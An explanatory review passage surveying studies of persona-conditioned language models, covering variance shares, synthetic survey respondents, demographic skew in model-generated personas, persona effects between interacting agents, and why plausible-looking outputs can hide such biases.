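Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues describe the residual as fluctuation between identical runs, but it also includes differences in how a prompt or model affects each persona. Their averages show such differences. Describing the moderate persona with numerical ratings instead of text lowered its mean questionnaire score from 21.1 to 15.1, while the same change raised the high persona's score from 28.2 to 30.1. The two effects differ by 7.9 points on a 36-point scale, although the prompt's reported share is only 0.5%. The moderate persona also scored 15.7 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.1 in GPT OSS 120B, although the model's reported share is 0.3%.

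This undermines the conclusion that the choice of prompt hardly matters, at least for anyone simulating a moderate case. The main finding still holds, because the residual is about 7%, so interactions cannot account for more than that, and the runs must be at least as stable as the researchers reported. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which applied the same levels of ADHD to student personas, found that the model family substantially changed how strongly the persona came through.

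Separating interactions from noise requires repeated runs of each combination. *Machine individuality* (2026) used repetitions in this way to distinguish a model's consistent peculiarities in rating particular words from random variation. Haase and colleagues' 100 runs served the same purpose. For each model and prompt, they subtracted what the two averages would predict from the actual score:

interaction = score for this model and prompt − (model's average + prompt's average − overall average)

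The persona prompt had the clearest effect, tripling the variance between models from 0.037 with the baseline prompt to 0.112. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality with the persona prompt but as low as 11th with others, whereas Gemini 3 Pro always ranked first or second.

Even when a study estimates interactions, their shares of the variation can be hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues found that no interaction accounted for more than 4.2% of the variation in political stance, and concluded that personas and user signals act largely additively. But differences between the news items accounted for 58% to 66% of the variation, which makes every other share look small. In Llama-3.3-70B, the interaction between the user's identity and opinion accounted for only 1.2% of the variation, but that is not small relative to the effects it modifies, since identity accounted for 4.2% and opinion for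 6.0%.

On Schelb and colleagues' depression questionnaire, reversing the order of the answer options lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B enough to change their severity category, while Qwen's score rose slightly. How the models compared therefore depended on the order of the options.

### A survey test with 2,592 combinations

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Crainic, Yee and Koh examined how much six choices that a researcher has to make affect synthetic respondents: the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the number of example answers and the temperature, which controls randomness. With six models, these choices gave 2,592 defensible combinations. The researchers ran a specification-curve analysis, testing 600 of the combinations on three questions from the 2024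 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters.

The model was the dominant factor on two of the three questions. On the third, gun control, question framing explained 16% of the variation and the model 6.5%, the next largest share. None of the other four choices explained more than the model did, so all six separately account for at most about 49% of the variation on gun control. Roughly half or more therefore came from combinations of choices or from randomness, and a researcher who settled on one framing would have removed only a modest part of the variation.

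The direction of the difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans was much more stable. It was consistent in 95% of the combinations of model and prompt on two questions and 83% on the third, far above the threshold of about 49% that the researchers obtained by shuffling the data.

The simulation exaggerated the disagreement between the parties. On the questions the researchers considered well posed, the simulated gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap among real voters. If the real parties were 20 points apart, the simulated parties would be 34 to 43 points apart. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't necessarily correct this, because an error that most prompts and models share remains in the average. A campaign could use such a simulation to guess which party is more likely to support a policy, but not to estimate how many voters it would gain or lose.

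*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the exaggeration. Suchecki and Florès created 14,000 synthetic respondents by giving two models the country, circumstances and values of real participants in the European Social Survey. The models answered 15 questions that the same participants had answered. Suchecki and Florès measured the share of the variation in each set of answers that the persona accounted for. They also measured the amount of variation the persona produced, on a scale where the total variation among the real respondents equals 1.

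| Source of answers | Persona's share of variation | Total variation | Variation explained by persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 19% | 1 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73% | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The figures are averages over the questions, so the last column is not exactly the product of the other two. Real people with similar profiles often disagree, while the models gave answers closer to the typical one for each profile. Personas therefore produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation as the same characteristics did among real people. A large persona share can mean that synthetic respondents differ from real people, so the 90% in *Stable Personas* does not by itself show realism.

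In the table, GPT-5-mini has a larger persona share than Gemini, even though its personas changed the answers less. Its share is larger because its answers varied less overall.

### What a variance share cannot show

Variance shares are calculated from squared effects, so they do not show an effect's direction. A persona that widens a gap by 5 points can have the same share as one that narrows it by 5 points. In the Spanish-language advice experiment described earlier, where two models favoured names of opposite status, each model's variance share would show that names mattered, but not which names the model favoured.

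A factor that explains only a small share of the variation can also do serious harm. Suppose a hiring assistant recommends interviews for 54% of one group and 46% of another equally large and equally qualified group. Overall, it recommends 50% of applicants, so the variance of its yes-or-no decisions is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's rate is 0.04 from the average, so group membership explains 0.04² / 0.25, or 0.64% of the variation. Yet for every 1,000 applicants from each group, the second group would receive 80 fewer recommendations.

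*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots reinforce one-sided emotional attachments, classed the persona as a minor influence rather than a negligible one. The persona accounted for only 3.1% of the random variation, but its standard deviation was 19.8% of the residual's, and the researchers had decided in advance to call it negligible only below 15%. Standard deviations are in the units of the score, while variance shares are based on their squares, so a share can make a small effect look negligible. The researchers noted that four personas were too few for a precise estimate.

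An average share can also hide which groups are harmed. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' answers with American data from the World Values Survey. Adding a persona barely changed most answers. The distortions were concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented groups, which contribute little to an average because they are small.

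A share also does not carry over to settings that the researchers did not test. In the simulated social networks of *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026), the model's share of the variation in engagement rose from 10.2% to 31.7% as the number of models in a network went from two to four. A longer conversation can also change the result. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues extended their test to 18 turns, the persona's share of the judges' ratings was 80%, compared with 90% for the single workday account. Between the sixth turn and the last, the average rating of the high-ADHD persona fell from 17.5 to 14.0, while the model's own questionnaire answers stayed almost the same.

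## Bias in systems where several models work together

Many applications pass text through several language models, so that one model's output becomes part of the next one's prompt. A company testing a product might have one model write customer personas, another answer questions as those customers, and another judge the answers. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the personas, but here a model chooses them, and any skew in its choices carries over into every later stage.

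An auditor who tests each stage alone can miss the resulting bias. Suppose that half of all voters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. One model writes the personas and another answers for them. The simulated level of support is

support = s × d + (1 − s) × r

where s is the share of Democrats among the personas, and d and r are the rates of support among the simulated Democrats and Republicans.

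| Invented data | Democrats among personas | Support among Democrats | Support among Republicans | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accurate | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Persona writer skewed | 70% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Answering model exaggerates | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Both errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 58% |

With balanced personas, the answering model's exaggeration doesn't change the total, so an auditor might dismiss it as harmless. With skewed personas, it doubles the error from 4 points to 8. The interaction, 58 − 54 − 50 + 50 = 4 points, is the product of two errors, since the share of Democrats is 20 points too high and the gap between the parties is 20 points too wide. An exaggeration of this size is realistic, because Crainic and colleagues found that simulated party gaps were about twice the real ones.

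### Models that write the personas

Skewed personas also occur in practice. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li and colleagues (2025) compared simulated populations with the results of US presidential elections and opinion surveys. Their personas ranged from short lists of census characteristics to life stories written by a model. The more of each persona the model had written, the further the simulated results drifted from the real ones. With one type of generated persona, the Democrats won every state in a simulation of the 2024 presidential election, whereas Donald Trump won 31 of the 50 in the real one.

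When a model writes a longer description for the answering model, every detail it adds is a guess, and guesses biased in the same direction accumulate. The text may also be more positive in tone than human writing. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* reports an average positive sentiment score of 5.99 for model-generated content and 5.60 for human content.

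Adding steps can reduce bias. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024), two methods that used a single prompt for each persona leaned strongly towards the Democrats, and a multi-step method reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. The effect of a step depends on whether it adds information about real voters or only more of the model's own assumptions.

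A model can also invent a population's demographics from information that barely mentions them. For *The Personality Trap*, researchers gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe each person, including gender, sexual orientation and politics. They then altered the questionnaires to give everyone the maximum score for psychoticism, leaving the other traits unchanged. Psychoticism has more to do with hostility, impulsiveness and disregard for convention than with psychosis.

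| Share of invented people | GPT-4o, original answers | GPT-4o, maximum psychoticism | GPT-3.5, original answers | GPT-3.5, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 5% | 91% | 89% |
| Non-binary | 29% | 89% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| LGBTQ+ | 30% | 94% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Politically progressive | 35% | 98% | 16% | 39% |

Disregard for convention might justify some of the political shift, but it hardly justifies a population that is 89% non-binary. The researchers warn that the association could present minority identities as pathological. It would also confound later stages of a pipeline. If an experimenter used GPT-4o's personas to compare how people with high and low psychoticism respond to an advertisement, a difference in their responses could come from the gender identities and political views the model had added.

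GPT-4o had completed the questionnaires while playing 826 personas, 655 of them (79%) female, but only the answers went on to the next stage. From the same answers, GPT-4o then generated a population that was 26% female, and GPT-3.5 generated one that was 91% female. Neither model could have recovered the original share from personality answers alone, so the shares they produced reflect the models' built-in assumptions. Because no real people completed the questionnaires, the study can't show what the models would do with human answers.

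In many pipelines, the persona writer starts with an occupation. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked four models for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations and compared them with official labour statistics. They report more than 1.5 million personas, although the sample sizes they describe add up to about 1.27 million. For each occupation, they calculated the share of personas that had the most common gender and the most common race. The table gives the median across occupations.

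| Model | Most common gender | Most common race |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

Real occupations are much more mixed by gender. They averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same gender) to 1 (an even split), while the models averaged between 0.15 and 0.45.

This concentration could hide a bias in the next stage. Suppose an auditor uses DeepSeek's personas to test whether a hiring assistant treats men and women in the same occupation differently. In at least half of the occupations, all the candidates would have the same gender, so the auditor couldn't compare how the assistant treats men and women.

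The models sometimes reversed the existing gender majority instead of exaggerating it. This happened in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and 20 of those reversals favoured women. Women are 23% of American chefs, but most of the chef personas from each of the four models were women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the labour statistics.

On average, the models overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, and underrepresented White workers by 31 and Black workers by 9. Part of the White shortfall arises because the official categories can count a Hispanic worker as White too, while fewer than 1% of the personas had more than one label. This difference can't explain the most extreme cases, such as Gemini making 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

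The evidence is less clear on whether the models overrepresent women in general. Separate estimates for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek put women 7 to 11 percentage points above their real share in a typical occupation, but the pooled estimate for all four models puts them 6 points below it. The audit also used only one prompt template, and another wording might have produced a different mix.

Replacing the model that writes the personas might not help much. All four models underrepresented Black workers by about 11 points in a typical occupation, so a pipeline that mixed their personas would keep that error. Newer models aren't reliably better. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, generated 120,000 personas with 12 models and found that some biases that had shrunk in one release returned in a later one.

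Researchers often don't report whether their personas match the population they want to study. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies published between 2023 and 2025, and only 35% of them discussed how representative the personas were.

### Personas that influence one another

When agents (copies of a model, each with its own prompt) exchange messages, one agent's persona can affect how the others respond to its messages. *From Single to Societal* measures this by keeping the opening messages fixed and changing only the persona labels. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each did two tasks. In one, agents that started with different answers to a difficult science question had to agree on one of them. In the other, an agent tried to change another's position on a claim, such as that police officers should have to wear body cameras.

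The researchers gave a persona to only one of two agents at first, and used two measures:

- **Trustworthiness** is how often the agent without a persona adopts the persona's position.
- **Insistence** is how often the agent with the persona keeps its own position.

Changing the persona's gender or race produced an average gap between the highest and lowest groups of 6.7 percentage points in trustworthiness and 4.7 points in insistence.

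White personas had the lowest trustworthiness of the four racial groups in all three models and on both tasks. In GPT-4o's persuasion task, the other agent adopted a White persona's position 66.4% of the time, compared with 76.3% to 78.7% for Hispanic, Black and Asian personas. The rate with no persona was 67.9%, so the gap came mostly from increased agreement with the other groups rather than reduced agreement with White personas.

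The pattern for men was less consistent. They had the lowest trustworthiness of the five gender groups in four of the six combinations of model and task, but the highest with DeepSeek on the science questions. The conclusion that advantaged groups are also less insistent has exceptions. For example, White personas were the most insistent racial group in the persuasion task with Gemini.

When both agents had personas, the researchers observed that the effects of trustworthiness and insistence appeared to add. Their figures for DeepSeek's persuasion task allow a rough check. Without personas, an agent adopted the other's position 75.4% of the time. Giving the persuader a woman's persona raised this rate by 5.0 percentage points, and giving the listener a man's persona raised it by 0.4. Adding these effects gives an expected rate of 80.8% for a man listening to a woman, and the actual rate was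 78.8%. For a trans woman listening to a non-binary persuader, the expected rate was 72.1% and the actual rate was 71.8%.

However, agents also agreed more often with others who had the same persona, and adding the separate effects of the speaker's and listener's personas can't explain that. If the effects only added, matching pairs would have the same average as all pairs, because both averages weight every persona equally as speaker and as listener. Matching pairs had a higher average in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest difference was for race in Gemini's persuasion task, where an agent adopted the other's position 46.0% of the time when their personas matched and 33.7% of the time overall. An auditor who gave a persona to only one agent at a time would miss this interaction.

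Some gaps grew in larger groups. In Gemini, Black personas were 10 points more successful at persuading a White persona than the reverse, and the difference rose to 27 points as the number of persuaders increased. GPT-4o's final accuracy on the science questions also depended on the labels. It was about 10% higher when Black personas started with the correct answer and White personas with the wrong one than when the researchers swapped the labels.

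When Gemini worked alone, in the test mentioned in the first section, its accuracy varied by 2.2 points between genders. Its trustworthiness varied by 10.8 points on the same kind of question, which supports attributing these biases to the interaction. The DeepSeek results don't support this, since accuracy varied by 4.4 points and trustworthiness by only 2.6. The fixed opening messages are better evidence. Their wording was the same under every label, so the persuader's ability can't explain why the other agent's first reply changed.

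The prompts may have made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. They instructed each agent to mirror the "knowledge and abilities" of its persona, which invites stereotypes about competence, and they explicitly stated the other agents' identities. All three models are also well behind current ones.

### Networks that mix different models

When a system mixes models, agents can also respond differently to one another because of the model behind each persona. Roytburg and Ippolito studied this in a simulated social network. They took their personas from accounts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Each persona had a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. The agents ran on five open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters: gpt-oss, Qwen3, Magistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 4.

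Each simulation lasted 100 steps. At every step, about 30% of the agents read a feed of posts and then wrote a post or a comment. The prompts never mentioned which model an agent used.

To separate the effects of model and persona, Roytburg and Ippolito divided the personas in each network into equal groups, one for each model, then repeated the simulation with the groups assigned to different models. If all the activists in a network ran only on gpt-oss and all the moderates only on Magistral, activists might attract more comments because of their model, even if the personas made no difference.

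Posts by gpt-oss agents drew the most comments in 94% of the two-model and three-model networks that included them, while posts by Magistral agents drew fewer than their share. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss and 8.9 on Magistral.

The table shows how much of the variation in comments per post each factor explains by itself across all 214 simulations. The last column is for the simulation run, which covers anything that made one network busier than another.

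| Models in network | Agents | Simulations | Model | Persona | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 15.6% | 7.0% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 31.7% | 5.6% | 4.9% |

In two-model networks, the run mattered more than the model and persona combined. The model's share of the variation rose even when each agent was compared only with others in the same run, so the rise was not just a result of the run's share falling and leaving less other variation in the total. In these within-run comparisons, the model explained 6.7%, 14.9% and 31.6% of the variation when predicting agents left out of the analysis. The persona's figures were 6.8%, 2.5% and −7.0%, where a negative number means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

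Other things change from row to row besides the number of models. The networks also grew from 20 to 40 agents, so part of the increase could be due to size. The mix of models changed as well. Of the ten possible pairs, three include neither gpt-oss nor Magistral, the two models with the most distinctive effects, and only one includes both. All 24 four-model networks included both, and none included Gemma. This change in mix would raise the model's share even if adding models had no effect. The four-model networks also used only two random selections of personas.

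A constant preference can also look stronger when the mix includes more models. Suppose agents are always twice as likely to comment on a gpt-oss post as on any other. In a two-model network, gpt-oss would get two-thirds of the comments, or 1.33 times its fair share, and in a four-model network it would get two-fifths, or 1.6 times its fair share. The measured excess of comments from other models rose from 48% with three models to 93% with four. A constant preference would have raised it only to about 57%, so it can't fully explain the increase.

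Another 39 four-model networks did include Gemma, which came last in 30 of them, although it had been close to neutral in two-model networks. A developer who tested only pairs of models would not have expected this result.

The preference seems to come from how the models write. A simple classifier identified the model behind a post or comment with 92% accuracy, compared with 33% for the persona. Once the analysis included the length and style of the posts, knowing the model barely helped to predict comments. Length alone explained about half of gpt-oss's advantage in the four-model networks. Even with all this information, the analysis predicted only about a quarter of the variation.

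The platform's rules also mattered. The simulations normally stopped a model's agents from posting once they had written too large a share of the posts. When Roytburg and Ippolito removed this limit in one three-model network, GLM-4 flooded the feed, and gpt-oss went from receiving 27% more comments than expected to 52% fewer. The preference for gpt-oss also disappeared when every agent saw the same ranked feed. These checks used few simulations, but they suggest that the result depends on how a platform selects posts as well as on its mix of models.

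### Adding a critic to reduce bias

Extra agents can also remove bias. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 short statements, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. They asked eight kinds of question about the writer, such as which adjectives fit or whether the writer is a software engineer or a janitor. With a plain prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the 15 statements in African American English and 8 of the 15 in Standard American English.

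The researchers compared the plain prompt with three attempts to reduce the bias. One told the model to act as an unbiased analyst, and another told it to reason step by step about whether dialect was influencing its answer. In the third, one agent answered, a critic looked for unsupported or stereotyped assumptions, and another agent revised the answer. A separate model then rated the bias in every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for African American English.

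| Model | Plain prompt | Unbiased role | Step-by-step reasoning | Pipeline with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The pipeline produced the smallest gap in all three models. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in Claude, but Llama's gap was larger with it, so a developer could not have chosen the best prompt for one model by testing the other.

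Many of the smaller differences could be chance, because each average covers about 120 answers and the ratings varied widely. A rough calculation suggests that only differences of at least about 0.8 points between methods are reliable for Claude and Llama. By that standard, all three methods reduced bias in Claude, but the pipeline's advantage over the other two is uncertain. In Llama, the pipeline was clearly better than step-by-step reasoning, but its improvement over the plain prompt is borderline. Phi-4 Mini had little bias to remove.

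Flaws in the sentence pairs add some uncertainty. One "standard" sentence contains "ain't" and differs from its dialect counterpart only in having "doing" instead of "doin", which probably makes the measured gap smaller. Another pair changes "exhausted" to "tired as hell", so the model could be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

The experiment also can't show whether the extra agents caused the difference, because the pipeline gave the system a second attempt at each answer and an explicit instruction to look for stereotypes. A single agent that wrote an answer and then revised it in a separate step might have done equally well. Lower ratings don't always mean fairer judgements, because a refusal or a vague answer contains little that the rating model could score as biased. With step-by-step reasoning, for example, Claude sometimes refused to choose adjectives or names.

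A critic like this would be less useful for checking a model that writes personas, because it reads one answer at a time. There is nothing wrong with a single persona who is a Hispanic housekeeper, and the skew that van der Linden and colleagues found is visible only when someone counts thousands of personas.

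## Why answers that look right can hide these biases

Someone who reads personas one at a time to see whether they are believable has the same blind spot as that critic. This reader is checking face validity, which is whether an output or a test looks right on inspection. It is the easiest check to do, and language models tend to pass it because they are trained to produce text that resembles what people write.

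### Reading samples and rating realism

Researchers often check AI-generated personas only lightly. In *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*, Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 articles on personas that represent the users of a product or service, and found no clear evaluation in 37 of them. Among the other 44 articles, 25 relied on human evaluators, 10 used computed measures such as vocabulary variety, and 9 compared the personas with reference data or an established standard.

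Amin and colleagues don't count how many articles assessed only face validity. Their nearest figure covers only the 12 articles in which a language model helped with the evaluation, four of which used it to judge whether personas seemed credible. Several of the human evaluations also used questionnaires about how credible, clear and complete a persona seemed.

Ratings of personas can miss these biases, as two studies in the review show. Jung and colleagues asked 148 people to rate personas, and those made with a language model scored higher for consistency, clarity, completeness, credibility and fluency than those made without one. Shailja Gupta and Rajesh Ranjan compared generated technology professionals with LinkedIn data. About 72% of the generated professionals had attended elite universities, compared with 9% of the real ones. A software engineer with a degree from a famous university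 is credible, so a credibility rating would not reveal this bias.

Asking a model to rate realism has the same limitation. In some of the articles, the same model wrote and evaluated the personas, so its ratings may also have favored its own biases. For example, a model that associates engineers with elite universities may not give a lower realism score to an engineer persona who attended one.

Reading a model's written reasoning is not a dependable way to detect these biases. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the researcher Weiyan Shi warns that such reasoning "may not be linked to the final output". An AI hiring assistant could therefore give an acceptable reason for a decision that depended on something else.

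### Matching totals with the wrong combinations

Comparing a set of personas with official statistics can show that it has too many elite graduates. But these comparisons usually check one attribute at a time, so a set can match every total and still have the wrong combinations of attributes.

| 100 people (invented data) | Degree | No degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25 real, 50 generated | 25 real, 0 generated | 50 in both |
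| Men | 25 real, 0 generated | 25 real, 50 generated | 50 in both |
| Total | 50 in both | 50 in both | 100 in both |

Half of the generated people are women and half have degrees, as in the real population. But every generated woman has a degree and no generated man does. If an auditor used these personas to test a hiring assistant, a preference for graduates would look like a preference for women.

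Populations with the same totals can differ in how the attributes are combined. If *a* is the number of women with degrees, the other three cells must be 50 − *a*, 50 − *a* and *a*, so any value of *a* from 0 to 50 gives the same totals. Cramér's V measures how strongly two attributes are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. In this table it equals |*a* − 25| / 25, which is 0 for the real population and 1 for the generated one.

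Averages can hide other problems in the same way. Interactions can cancel out when an analyst pools several models, and gaps between groups can remain even when the average tone improves.

### An audit of a million Korean personas

In April 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million fictional Korean adults. A statistical model and the language model Gemma 4 31B generated them from official statistics. According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation independently of the others. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) tests how that assumption affects the combinations of traits in the personas.

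The totals for age, sex and province were very close to the official ones, with an average error of 0.06 percentage points in a province's share of the population. The match was worse for education, where the share of people with bachelor's degrees was 7.1 points too high.

The combination of sex and occupation was much less accurate:

| Share of women | Generated personas | Official statistics |
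|---|---|---|
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Professionals | 49.0% | 48.3% |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |

The invented table contained an association that the population lacked, whereas these personas weaken a real one. Cramér's V for sex and occupation was 0.21 in the personas and 0.36 in the official data, so the personas kept about 58% of the association. Bae's rule flags anything below 70%. When Bae sorted the job titles into official categories by a different method, the figure rose to between 71% and 73%, just enough to pass. Whether the personas pass therefore depends on the sorting method, but under both methods they include far too many women in male-dominated occupations.

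Military service is a clearer failure. Korean men must serve, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Even if nobody served after 22, roughly 15% of men aged 19 to 25 would be on active duty. Among male personas in that age group, the share was 1.1%, lower than among male personas in their early thirties.

The personas' fields of study were also only loosely connected to their occupations. In a survey of graduates, 83% of those with education degrees worked in professional jobs, compared with 40% of the personas with such degrees. The survey covered only recent graduates and dates from 2018, but restricting the comparison to personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees didn't close the gap.

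Bae also checked two combinations that were expected to match: sex with marital status, and first names with sex and year of birth. Both passed. The names came from official records that include the year of birth, so the second result mainly confirms that the method doesn't fail every combination.

Personas can match official data on an overall measure and still be wrong about particular groups. The association between sex, age and being in the labour force was about as strong in the personas as in the official data (Cramér's V of 0.42 against 0.39). But 61% of the male personas under 30 were in the labour force, compared with 45% of men that age in reality, and the figures for people over 60 were about 13 points too low. Cramér's V measures only the strength of an association, so errors in different directions can leave it almost unchanged.

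Bae then applied a similar check to NVIDIA's personas for six other countries. In the American set, about half of the construction labourers were women, compared with about 4% in official data. The French set had no large deviations, but its occupational categories were so broad that they could have hidden some.

The extra women in male-dominated jobs are a bias only in that they depart from a human reference. A company that wants varied characters to test an app might prefer them, while a researcher estimating the opinions of Korean machine operators would get about three times too many women. The audit cannot show whether NVIDIA intended the more equal mix or whether it came from Gemma or the sampling software.

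### Survey answers that are too consistent

A synthetic respondent's answers can also look reasonable individually but relate to one another in the wrong way. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, started with survey answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about organizational change, work engagement and job performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, role, education and type of employer. Each model then filled in the questionnaire as each of the 100 employees.

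They scored the results from 0 to 1 by combining five comparisons with the human data: the distribution of answers to each question, the correlations between questions, the consistency of one scale, an indirect effect between attitudes and performance, and differences between groups. They also scored answers from a Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that contains no language model and copies only how often people choose each answer and how strongly pairs of answers are correlated.

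| Source of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 0.89 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| Best language model (MiniMax-M3) | 0.81 |
| Median language model | 0.71 |
| Average of all the models' answers | 0.56 |

The copula had an advantage because it was fitted to real answers to the same questionnaire, while the models were given only profiles. The comparison is a good reason to use the copula for a researcher who already has 163 completed questionnaires, but a researcher who has none can't use it. The close result between the copula and the best model also depends on how the five comparisons are weighted.

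More generally, the models' answers varied too little and agreed with one another too much. The typical spread of a simulated respondent's answers was 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real employee. The models avoided the ends of the scale and used the midpoint more often.

This can make the data look better than real data. Survey researchers use Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently the questions on a scale go together, and usually treat a high value as a good sign. Alpha was higher for the models than for the humans in 79% of comparisons. But questions meant to measure different things also became harder to tell apart. On average, the model data failed a standard test of whether two scales measure different things in 67% of comparisons, while the human data failed it in 33%.

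Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may reduce a persona to a single impression, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every related question. A real employee might finish their own tasks on time but rarely help colleagues. A model relying only on "hardworking" would give the employee high marks for both, and neither answer would seem odd by itself.

Overly consistent answers can also distort conclusions about cause and effect. Employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and engaged employees reported better performance. This indirect effect was 0.16 among the employees but 0.42 for the median model. Seven other indirect effects were indistinguishable from zero among the employees, but four of them were significant in the models' combined answers. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the combined sample was much larger than the human one and could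 detect smaller effects. But the median model produced two of the seven by itself, with only about 100 respondents.

Given one questionnaire answered by a model and one answered by a person, a simple classifier would pick out the synthetic one 99% of the time for the median model. So the answers contained clear signs of their origin, although someone reading a single questionnaire might not notice them.

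A high overall score didn't guarantee useful data either. The researchers used each model's answers to build a formula that predicted performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. The formula from MiniMax-M3, which had the highest overall score, did worse than guessing the average for everyone. The formula from MiniMax-M2.7, which came second, did as well as one based on human answers.

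The models got some group differences right. Changing a persona's role between manager and non-manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and other employees. Changing the persona's gender moved them by only 0.06, and the human data showed no reliable gender difference. Answers with the wrong internal structure can therefore still show group differences of about the right size.

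All of this comes from a single sample, collected in one country during the first COVID-19 lockdown. The models also ran with minimal reasoning. In a test of six models, more reasoning raised the scores of three and lowered those of the other three.

### Combinations of answers that miss real people

Correct correlations between questions still don't guarantee that the synthetic population resembles the real one person by person. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a single point. They then measured how far each real person was from the nearest synthetic one. Distance here is the average difference between two people's answers. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is

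coverage gap = D(human to nearest synthetic) / D(human to nearest other human)

where D is the distance that 95% of the human respondents fall within. If 95% of people have another human within 0.30 and a synthetic respondent within 0.36, the gap is 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2. A second sample of real people should score about 1.

Kumagae and Kaneko used American data from the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They grouped real people who shared characteristics such as sex and age, and compared them with 100 synthetic respondents who had the same characteristics. The six models ranged from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to Llama 3.3 70B and included small commercial models from OpenAI and Google.

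| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Language models with corrected totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The third row comes from a deliberately crude generator that draws each answer at random from the real answers to that question. It could create someone who attends church every week and considers religion unimportant, but its respondents still covered the real population better than the language models' did.

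For the last row, Kumagae and Kaneko changed the models' answers so that the totals for every question matched the human ones. About half of the gap remained, but a researcher who compared only the totals would have seen an almost perfect match.

The models failed in two ways. Llama's synthetic people clustered around typical respondents, leaving out people with unusual combinations of views. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano produced combinations unusually far from any real respondent's. Generating more people didn't solve the problem. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13, while the crude generator reached 1.00.

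Checking correlations isn't always enough to detect this. On the World Values Survey, the crude generator scored 0.994 on one published correlation measure, while two halves of the human sample scored 0.995 against each other. The measure tracks how answers vary between demographic groups, so shuffling answers among people within a group doesn't change the score, even though it breaks up every individual's set of views.

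The models did poorly partly because each prompt contained only one question and at most three of their earlier answers, which makes contradictions likely. When the prompts included all earlier answers, the gap shrank for every model on both surveys, but it was significantly smaller than the crude generator's in only two of the 12 cases. The copula still did better in every case. However, it was fitted to the same people used for the comparison, so its results show what is possible with access to real answers, not what a researcher without them could achieve.

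### Answers that fit the profile but not the person

If five people with the same profile rate their trust in politicians as 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, a model that answers 5 for each of them gets the average exactly right but removes all the variation in their answers.

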